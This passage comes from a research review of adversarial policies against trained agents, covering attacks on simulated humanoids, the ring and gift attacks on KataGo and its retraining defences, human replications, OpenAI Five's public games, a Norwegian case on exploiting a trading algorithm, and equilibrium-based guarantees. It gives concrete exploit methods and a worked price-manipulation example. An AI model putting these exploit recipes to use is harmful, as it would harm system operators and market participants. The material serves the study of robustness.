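|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the torso, in metres | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Orientation, as four numbers | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| Horizontal position and joint angles | Same | Same | 0 |

The ℓ∞ distance between the two poses is 1.2, and the ℓ2 distance is √(1.2² + 0.29² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.4. If the body is also contorted, so that ten of the joint angles differ by half a radian, the ℓ2 distance rises to about 2.1.

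Zhang and colleagues trained and attacked their own simulated humanoid at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.075. Their humanoid has no opponent, so the comparison is between different tasks. They apply the radius to normalised readings, and normalising usually means dividing each reading by its standard deviation. If we also assume that a normal blocker's height varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, lying down changes the normalised height by 6 units, or 80 times the radius.

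The conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. For a drop of 1.2 m to fit within a radius of 0.075, the blocker's normal height would need a standard deviation of at least 16 m. Zhang and colleagues used their largest radius, 1.5, for an arm that reaches for a target. That radius would cover the drop if the standard deviation were at least 0.8 m, which is still implausible for a robot that mostly stands.

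Budgets for a whole episode fall even further short. Over 100 steps, observations of a blocker lying still differ from those of a standing one by about 14 in the ℓ2 norm and 220 in the ℓ1 norm, while the budgets of Li and colleagues go up to 1.

Here too, a larger radius would take too much noise. The CAMP method, which comes from a different group of Wang and colleagues than the attack on KataGo, has this formula:

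radius = σ · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r)].

Here σ is again the standard deviation of the noise, r is a total reward that the noisy agent reaches with probability at least p, and ξ is the expected reward that the user wants guaranteed. If p is 99% and ξ is half of r, the radius is 2.33σ. A radius of 14 then requires a σ of about 6, which would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of about 6 m to a torso height of 1.4 m.

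### Unfamiliar activity in the victim's network

Distances between raw observations weight all directions equally. An observation of a blocker five metres to the left may be far from other observations in the ℓ2 norm even if the victim often sees a blocker there. Gleave and colleagues therefore examined the activations of the victim's network, which depend on what the network has learned to distinguish.

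They let a victim play against various opponents and recorded the outputs of the 128 units in its ordinary (non-memory) layers over 20,000 time steps per opponent. To the recordings made with one normal opponent, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. They used 20 clouds, so the probability density of an activity pattern h is

p(h) = w₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₂₀N(h; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀),

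where each cloud has a weight w, a centre μ and a shape Σ. A pattern near a heavy cloud gets a high density, and a pattern between or beyond the clouds gets a low one. They kept some recordings with the same opponent out of the fitting, to see what density normal play should get.

The adversarial policies produced the least likely activity, and opponents that moved at random produced activity only slightly more likely. Other normal opponents, trained from different starting points, produced activity almost as likely as the held-out recordings, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as unlikely as with a random opponent.

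Both the adversarial and the random opponents led the victims to unfamiliar observations, yet the runner nearly always beat the random ones. A monitor that raised an alarm when an observation had low density might catch the adversarial policies, but it would also stop the agent in many games it was about to win.

In a two-dimensional map of one kicker's activity, the points were more scattered with the adversarial goalkeeper than with a random one, and least scattered with a normal one. This is weaker evidence of a difference than the densities, because the mapping method distorts distances and the researchers chose its main setting to make the picture clear.

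There are two reasons to interpret the densities cautiously. First, the model learned what is normal from a single opponent, while the victims had trained against many versions of their opponents, so "unlikely" only approximates "rare in training". Second, the recorded activity also reflects the victim's readings of its own body. Falling over itself makes a runner's activity unusual, so some of the unfamiliarity may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Failure can't explain all of it, since the activity was nearly as unusual when the runner won against the random opponent.

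### Attackers with partial control

If unfamiliarity were all that mattered, attackers who stayed closer to normal behaviour would lose their advantage. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who have to stay closer because they control the opponent only part of the time. Examples are a hijacker who meets resistance and an attacker who wants to avoid notice. A single still picture of a robot lying in a contorted heap would reveal the attack.

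At each step, the attacker chooses the opponent's action with probability ε_π. Otherwise the opponent acts as it normally would. The opponent's overall policy is therefore

π_α(· | s) = (1 − ε_π) · π̂_α(· | s) + ε_π · π̃_α(· | s),

where π̂_α is the normal policy and π̃_α is the one the attacker trains. At ε_π = 1 the attacker has full control, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, and at ε_π = 0 there is no attack. Despite the notation, ε_π is not the radius of a ball. It limits how often the attacker acts and puts no limit on how far any single observation may lie from a normal one.

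With only partial control, the attacker can't simply hold a strange pose while the normal policy keeps trying to stand up. At ε_π = 0.2, the chance that the attacker controls ten given steps in a row is about one in ten million. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't change the game's true dynamics, so a detector that looks for impossible movements won't find it.

One experiment in RoboSumo, a set of wrestling games between multi-legged robots, compared two attackers that won equally often against the same kind of victim. One had partial control (ε_π = 0.2) and the other had full control. Among the readings that varied most in the victim's observations, the attacker with partial control caused a much smaller shift from the normal distribution.

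To put a number on such shifts, they used the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Imagine pairing every observation from attacked games with one from normal games. The squared distance is the smallest average squared difference that any pairing can achieve:

W₂² = min E‖x − y‖²,

with x from the attacked games and y from the normal ones. They measured it for attackers with ε_π of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 in three versions of the game. Partial control produced significantly smaller shifts than full control, and two other measures of the difference between distributions agreed.

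This measurement is weaker evidence than the comparison at equal win rates, because attackers with less control were also less effective. Against an undefended victim, they scored 0.90 with full control, 0.78 at ε_π = 0.7 and 0.59 at ε_π = 0.3, where 0.5 is an even match. The distance may have shrunk partly because the attacker did less.

A small average shift can also include large individual ones. Suppose a normal opponent's torso is always at 1.4 m. If an attacker keeps its torso at 0.2 m throughout, the average squared distance is 1.2² = 1.44. If it does so only a fifth of the time, the average drops to 0.29, but each time it lies down, the victim's reading is still 1.2 m from normal, far outside the certified radii. So the RoboSumo results show that an attacker can keep winning with a much smaller average distance, but not that the winning attacks would have fitted inside a norm ball.

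In the invented penalty shoot-out, the goalkeeper can lose its entire save rate while its observations stay ordinary. The kicker leans left and right equally often, as normal kickers do. The attacker controls only the shot, with probability ε_π, and always sends the ball away from the lean. The goalkeeper sees the usual mix of leans, so the Wasserstein distance between its observations and normal ones is zero at every level of control. Its save rate is 90% · (1 − ε_π), which is 72% when the attacker controls a fifth of the shots, 27% at seven tenths, and zero with full control.

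## Experiments on defended agents

Most of the victims described so far had no defence against the attackers that beat them. The obvious defence is to train the victim against its attacker, but an attacker can then train again, so a fair test needs a new attacker as well as the old one.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass in two ways. One copy played only against the adversarial blocker that lies on the ground. The other copy faced either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random before each game.

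Both copies learned to beat the blocker that lies on the ground, cutting its win rate from 87% to about 10%. The first copy lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner. (The paper also reports the 87% and 48% figures as 86% and 47%.) Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against normal blockers but an attacker can easily manipulate.

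If these were the only two blockers, the second copy would be clearly better than the original runner. The lower of its two win rates is 43%, compared with about 13% for the original. By the rough estimate given earlier, a runner that blindfolded itself in a third of its games would do about as well as the second copy.

The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without touching it.

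The defence failed by win rate alone, but Gleave and colleagues see the attacker's change of tactic as a partial success because the retrained runner no longer falls over just from seeing its opponent. The attacker now has to make contact, so it must get its body into the runner's path, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. Even a perfect runner might sometimes lose to such a blocker, but it would be unlikely to lose most of its games to one that never gets up, so much of the runner's exploitability probably remains.

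Neither copy had any training against falsified observations. To test whether such training helps, researchers could train one runner with Zhang and colleagues' method, then train new attackers against it and against an ordinary runner for the same number of steps. The certificate could not be used to predict the result, because a blocker that lies down is far outside the certified radius. Any protection would have to be a side effect, for example if the training made the runner less sensitive to its opponent's joints in general.

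### Robustness without a ball

Go programs are a better test of defences, because a lack of skill can't explain their defeats. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024; conference version 2025), Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. A robust image classifier gives the same answer throughout a norm ball around an input, but no useful ball exists around a Go position, so they first proposed three other definitions of robustness.

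A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill would not consistently and intentionally do much better than the program when given some of its decisions. A hypothetical all-knowing observer watches the program play and chooses when to hand a decision to the human, but gives no hints. Without the observer, the human would have to foresee the program's mistakes to know when to take over. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can stop an attack they have not noticed.

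*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the program at a chosen rate. The attacker is not allowed to use more computation per move than the program does. Since nobody can try every training method, experiments give only an upper limit. For a win rate of 50%, this limit is never higher than the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half its games against the original.

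*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues also have the program play a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is bad at correcting the mistakes the attacker provokes.

These definitions fit opponents who act within the rules much better than a norm ball does, but testing a program against trained attackers cannot certify that it meets the definitions.

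### KataGo's training on ring positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, started the first of the three defences in December 2022, after learning of the cyclic attack. He had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games begin from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Online players found more such positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, who writes as lightvector, explained that an early retrained network had learned to recognise the danger mostly in positions shortly before the capture. It would need further rounds of training to recognise the danger earlier. Until then, he thought, the network was "probably still quite exploitable" by anyone who set the trap early enough.

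The network that KataGo released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the Go researchers' website. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against this network. The attacker moved its ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. It won 47% of 400 games against the network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

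Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received about three times as much of this training as the one from May. It was superhuman at only 64 visits per move and never lost to the original attacker. They report that fine-tuning brought the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They do not state how many visits per move the victim used when the attacker won 92% of games. In their detailed results, the fine-tuned attacker's win rate fell from 65% when the victim used 4,096 visits to 27% when it used 65,536.

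The fine-tuned attacker builds almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker varied it. The researchers suspect that the defence removed many of the weaknesses, so the attacker had to specialise in one of the remaining ones.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings. They hoped it would explore more widely, and it found a different weakness.

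Following the attack requires two more facts about Go. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A rule called *superko* prevents endless games by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position.

The attacker leaves groups on the board that are dead because they have only one eye. KataGo has a single stone next to such a group and needlessly adds a second. The attacker captures both with one move. KataGo cannot immediately capture the stone that took them, because this would restore the position from before it added the second stone, which superko forbids. The attacker then completes the group's second eye, which makes the group alive.

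*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 344 it gave away two stones, which revived a large group of its opponent's, but it still seemed to be ahead. At move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost by 10.5 points.

This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much computing power as the network's. KataGo's observations were again accurate, and even marked any move that superko forbade.

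Wu investigated the cause and described his findings in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. In these positions, the network's predictions stay the same when he changes the superko rule in its input. The exact form of the rule almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order. His best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule for this shape. Since the mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves, search corrects it fairly easily, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits.

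In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the fine-tuned ring attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker no longer won any of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against a network from May 2024. They started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more V100 days. The new attacker builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped training because games against a deeply searching victim required too much compute.

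Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* also suggests why a defence against one ring does not protect against the next. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye, in how many liberties each group has and in whether the stones inside are alive, and these features can combine in an enormous number of ways. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them and few rings. Too little of what the network learns from other fights carries over to rings. An attacker needs only one or two of the resulting gaps, so it has no reason to look for the rest.

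### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If attackers keep finding new gaps, the victim could train against one attacker after another until no gaps are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this with the 2022 KataGo network that had lost to the original attacker. In each round, they trained the victim until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the updated victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

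Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on and continued to beat the earlier attackers. Over nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days, far less than the 5,114 for the attackers. Still, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though their opponents played very weak Go apart from one trick.

As with the runner, the defence made the agent somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim, though the final victim was still clearly superhuman.

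The final attacker, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It uses a ring with a very small group inside. To a human, the rings from all nine rounds look like variations on one idea, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate victims, as a real attacker probably would not have. Both learned to build rings again. They won 81% and 91% of games against the final victim when it used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The attackers did not need to search more than the victim to win at the lower setting. When the researchers cut the attackers' search from 600 visits to 64, both still won more than half their games.

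In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did badly against the victims they trained on, probably because they had got stuck refining a mediocre strategy. The final attacker beats all three of those victims, even when they search deeply. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds might therefore have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

A developer also cannot assume that an attacker whose training has levelled off will not improve further. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred V100 GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that also worked against deep search.

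### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable to rings all appear to use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. This fits Wu's idea that KataGo counts a ring's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he wrote that he was more than 70% confident that the problem came from convolutional networks together with too few examples of rings.

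Tseng and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and every layer can combine information from any patches, however far apart. They trained it from scratch by self-play so that it could not inherit mistakes from KataGo's games.

With 65,536 visits, the resulting program plays at about the level of the best humans or slightly above. It won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on a public Go server. *Vision transformer*, the website's page on this experiment, attributes the loss to a complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed.

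The new program was still vulnerable to rings. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although human amateurs beat that attacker. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

A 16-layer network might be too shallow to track a large ring, so the researchers built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to track. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle rings correctly. At about the same time, another group found that a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network was more robust than a convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

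The experiment rules out convolutions as the sole cause, but the shortage of examples remains a likely cause. In self-play, a program meets only an opponent that evaluates rings exactly as it does, so neither side has much reason to build or attack one. The transformer's training history is consistent with this explanation. As the transformer grew stronger through self-play, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a convolutional network that the researchers trained the same way for comparison.

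### How much the defences helped

The table shows results from Tseng and colleagues, including some they took from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
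| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
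| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The 10% in the first row was 14% in Wang and colleagues' paper, because the later paper puts the cost of training KataGo higher. The 467% is so large because the transformer had little training, while its attacker inherited all the training of the original one.)

The defences made KataGo harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits, exploitability was at least about 47 percentage points for the undefended network, 25 for the May 2024 network, and 9 for the victim after nine rounds. At 65,536 visits, that victim wins 58% of its games against the final attacker, so this result alone does not prove that it is exploitable at that visit count.

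However, every defence failed by the human standard. An amateur who took over at the right moment could stop the attacks almost every time, either by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is lost or by not offering the gift. A program that loses 42% of its games to such a simple plan has a serious flaw.

Whether attacks now take more computing power depends on how much the victim searches. *Beyond the Board*, in the version published by the research institute FAR.AI, says that the new attacks took more computing power than the one on undefended KataGo. That is true of the attackers that beat defended KataGo networks at high search. The one with the larger ring took 3,671 V100 days and the final attacker of the nine rounds took 7,337, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker. But the gift attacker took only 1,865. One of the two attackers trained separately against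 the final victim took 500 V100 days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original attacker had needed to exploit the undefended network. Starting from a working ring strategy can also save most of the computation, since the larger ring took only 293 additional V100 days.

Extra search helps defended victims more than it helped undefended ones. The original attacker still won 82% of its games when undefended KataGo made a million visits per move, whereas none of the later attackers won more than 56% against a defended KataGo network making 65,536 visits per move. But all the defended victims need more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat a copy of themselves, so they also fall short on inference-compute robustness.

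### KataGo networks since May 2024

The most recent network in the published tests is one that KataGo has since replaced. On 2 May 2024, KataGo released the first network of a larger, stronger type. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this type because they would have had to adapt their software first. Two stronger networks, trained by an outside contributor with support from the company ZhiziGo, followed in March and April 2026. KataGo's update log up to April 2026 does not mention how any of these networks perform against the ring or gift attacks, and no one seems to have published an attempt to train new attackers against them.

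KataGo has also begun to move away from convolutional networks. The notes to its May 2026 software release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. KataGo has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that offers analysis of Go games. The experiment with the vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem with rings.

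KataGo's own ratings cannot settle the question. They come from about two million games between KataGo networks, which KataGo mixes to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But no network in that pool trained specifically to beat another, as the attackers did.

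## Case reports: people who beat trained systems by permitted moves

The attackers in the experiments were programs that trained at length against a frozen copy of the victim. Case reports show whether a person can beat a publicly available system without such a copy. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody repeats the games with the opponent hidden from the system. People also tend to report their wins without counting their failures.

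### A Go player without computer help

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the game records of their cyclic attacker until he could capture rings of stones himself, without computer help during play. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, previously titled *Go has been un-solved*, puts him at about amateur sixth dan and compares this to an international master in chess. That is well below the level of the professionals these programs routinely beat.

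Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move. The paper shows one game against each and does not give the number of attempts. His match on the online server KGS is better documented. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by people outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. With so few games, his true win rate could be anywhere between 68% and almost 100%, but without the attack he would have expected to lose nearly every game.

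Pelrine also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's wall around the ring still had many gaps at move 141. The program could easily have saved its stones but did not, and it resigned at move 227.

The game against KataGo shows how he steered the program. By move 36 he had placed the small group that he wanted KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in its own ring, which helped set up its loss. By move 122 the ring was surrounded, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

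As in the matches against the trained attacker, the programs received the exact position and every move was legal. Pelrine also had no access to the networks' weights or outputs during play, and he had far fewer games to learn from than the attacker did. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one.

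KataGo had been public since 2019, but to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited the weakness before their attacker did. In a comment on the forum post, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that this is because the positions involved are rare. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news.

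Another commenter objected that the credit belongs to the algorithm, which needed a large amount of computing power to discover the strategy. The post's author replied that a chess player who finds a winning line with a computer still wins the game. Both points are right for judging the risk, because the strategy took heavy computation to find, but a skilled person could then use it with almost no further resources.

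### Later attempts, including failures

After players learned about rings, a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili published a collection of ring positions that KataGo, FineArt and a third program, Golaxy, all misjudge. Wang and colleagues mentioned the collection in the same forum discussion and added that the user seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. However, the fact that Golaxy misjudges prepared positions does not prove that a player could reach one in a real game against it.

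In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Pelrine tried to reproduce the newer attacks on defended programs. The paper reports his failed attempts, which is unusual for case reports.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned attacker's ring | 512 | Won, but needed over 20 attempts |
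| KataGo, December 2023 | Larger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of the attacks |

At one visit per move, Pelrine found it easy to provoke KataGo into giving away the two stones. It was harder to keep KataGo's lead small enough for the mistake to decide the game.

When KataGo searches more, the attack has two conflicting requirements. KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it, but must not search the next few moves, where the damage becomes visible. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those, and if there are none, it searches around the gift and finds the danger. The trained attacker can apparently balance the whole board precisely enough to win at 512 visits, but Pelrine could not.

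A ring allows a deeper trap because the losing move can come long before the capture. When Pelrine beat KataGo playing with 512 visits, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the ring. KataGo made the same mistake in that position with 4,096 visits.

The roughly 20 failed attempts suggest that KataGo's extra training on ring positions made the attack harder for people too. But the larger ring soon worked against the same network running with eight times as much search, so the protection depended on which ring the player copied.

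### Four days of public games against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five had trained by self-play over ten months and had just beaten the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) said the public games would test how exploitable the system was. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier program for one-on-one games.

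According to the official results in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly started. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

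Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games and that only three others won three in a row. These numbers are inconsistent with a count of 29 winning teams, because the other 25 teams would each need at least one win, bringing the total to at least 44. Player.One reported 22 winning teams, which would fit.

ONE Esports described the ten wins as a streak and attributed them to split-pushing, a tactic in which a team attacks buildings in several parts of the map at once and avoids big fights. The team had probably found something that worked reliably rather than getting lucky. GamesBeat reported that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games, and at that rate a team would win ten in a row only about once in 1.6 million tries.

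Split-pushing may have worked because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. Berner and colleagues describe these battles as part of its style, and early in training it fell far behind when opponents avoided fights. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation by having other teams use the tactic and comparing the results.

We also cannot credit the tactic with all 42 wins, because Berner and colleagues do not name any tactic when they report the losses. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, after 459 games, and may simply have played well. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes a comment from OpenAI that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" like those that work against hand-programmed opponents. Even the ten-win team probably needed a lot of ordinary skill, unlike the Go attacker, which loses to beginners.

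OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game at each step. These covered nearly everything a human player could see, and there is no report of anyone tampering with them. Split-pushing is a normal, legal tactic. However, ONE Esports mentioned allegations of cheating by human players, so some of the 42 wins may not have been legitimate.

The observations were accurate but incomplete, because each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. An opponent can therefore hide its movements, which is impossible in Go. While a human team moves through a hidden area, OpenAI Five may receive the same numbers as if that team were somewhere else. The distance between the two observations is then zero in every norm, yet the two situations may require different actions.

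The Arena results are only weak evidence that OpenAI Five had few exploitable flaws. People had four days to search for flaws before OpenAI retired the system from competition, whereas KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years. Hand-written parts of the system also made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, so a successful tactic might not have exploited the neural network.

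OpenAI also trained a much stronger opponent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If each side of the map came up equally often, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least about 48 percentage points, slightly more than undefended KataGo's. But Rerun learned by self-play and was probably just the better player, so its wins are not evidence of a blind spot like KataGo's.

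### Two traders and a pricing program

A Norwegian court case concerned people who learned to exploit a fixed trading policy by watching how it responded. The policy was an algorithm that the brokerage Timber Hill used to trade shares on the Oslo stock exchange. It followed pre-programmed rules and was not a trained neural network, so the case is not evidence of how trained policies fail.

The facts come from a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). For certain rarely traded shares, Timber Hill's program kept an offer to buy and a slightly higher offer to sell on the market all day, and earned the difference. Two day traders who did not know each other noticed that the program moved both prices after every trade, however few shares were traded.

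As an invented example of how to profit from this, suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade.

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 100. The program now buys at 100 and sells at 101.
2. The trader buys ten shares each at 101, 102, 103 and 104. The program now buys at 104. So far the trader has paid 104,100 kroner for 1,040 shares.
3. The trader sells half of the shares back at 104. The program lowers its price, and the trader sells the rest at 103. The sales bring in 107,640 kroner, for a profit of 3,540 before fees.

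Buying the 40 shares in the second step cost little, but it raised the price of all the others. The traders also used the reverse pattern, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to complete either version within minutes, before other investors interfered. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 cases and the other with 30, all between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross profits were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner.

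Nobody tampered with the program's data, which was correct throughout. The trades really took place, and the traders sometimes lost money on them. But the judges found that the trades gave misleading signals about demand. The kicker's lean in the invented shoot-out was likewise real but misleading.

The courts had to decide whether the traders had kept to the rules. A district court gave them suspended prison sentences in 2010, an appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two. But all five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The majority acquitted under a general principle of Norwegian criminal law that exempts conduct the legislature did not mean to punish.

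The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) explains in its English summary that the market seemed to accept the practice, and that the traders had acted openly and reacted to an inefficiency. The full judgment adds that they were small traders who could do little damage to the market, and the judge who wrote the leading opinion voted to acquit only with some doubt. In *Robotsaken*, his slides about the case, the prosecutor Knudsen (2012) asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when their counterparty was a robot. He answered that it would depend on the case, and pointed to a new EU regulation.

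The judges also disagreed about who should bear the losses from a predictable program. The judge who wrote the leading opinion argued that a company may reasonably accept some losses to people who exploit its program, because a better program could cost more than it saves. Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, replied that a human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, while the program kept making the same mistake for months and would continue until the people responsible for it discovered the flaw. Timber Hill eventually stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

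## Guarantees that range over opponents' strategies

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

The goalkeeper who dives at random saves half of all shots, whatever the kicker does. With an opponent guarantee, a developer makes the same kind of promise for a robot or a game program: the victim's expected reward stays at c or above against every opponent policy. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium provides the largest such c. Let π\* be the victim's equilibrium policy and α\* the opponent's, and write V(π, α) for J(π, α, 0), the victim's expected total reward when its sensors are accurate. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so

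V(π, α\*) ≤ V(π\*, α\*) ≤ V(π\*, α) for every π and every α.

The right-hand inequality guarantees that a victim playing π\* receives at least c = V(π\*, α\*). If some α pushed the reward below c, the opponent would gain by switching to it, because the game is zero-sum. The left-hand inequality shows that no other policy can guarantee more, since an opponent who plays α\* limits every policy to at most c.

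This argument applies however strange the opponent's behaviour looks, provided the rules allow it. It covers a blocker that writhes on the ground as well as one that stands.

The argument requires a zero-sum game. In other games, equilibrium means only that the opponent cannot raise its own reward, so an opponent willing to accept a lower reward may still harm the victim. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the attacker's reward as the negative of the victim's, whatever the original relationship between the two agents. This makes the game zero-sum, although the best reward the victim can guarantee itself may be low.

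Training usually gets only close to an equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, the victim's guarantee is V(π, α) − ε, where π and α are the trained policies, and its exploitability is at most 2ε. For example, a victim that wins 50% of games against its training partner, with an ε of 3 percentage points, is guaranteed to win at least 47% against any opponent. If ε is unknown, the 50% win rate doesn't guarantee any win rate against other opponents.

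### PATROL

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks towards such an equilibrium in *PATROL*, which they present as the first provable defence against adversarial policies. Guo and Wu had earlier led the work on two of the attacks on simulated athletes.

They first considered two defences from image classification. One was randomised smoothing, the noise-adding technique behind Kumar and colleagues' certificates. They ruled it out because their attacker cannot perturb the environment, so the noise would have nothing to protect against.

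The other approach was to retrain the victim and the attacker against each other in turn. A game called matching pennies shows why this can fail. Each player shows heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match. Suppose the victim shows tails a little too often. The best attacker always shows heads, so the retrained victim always shows heads too. The next attacker then always shows tails, the next victim switches to tails, and the cycle continues forever. Each new policy beats the opponent it was trained against but loses to the next one. Guo and colleagues ran ten rounds of such retraining in You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a toy game, and the policies did not settle in any of them.

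PATROL instead trains a small population of policies for both sides of the game:

1. Start with K pairs of policies, each with one policy for the first player and one for the second.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in the population that does best against it.
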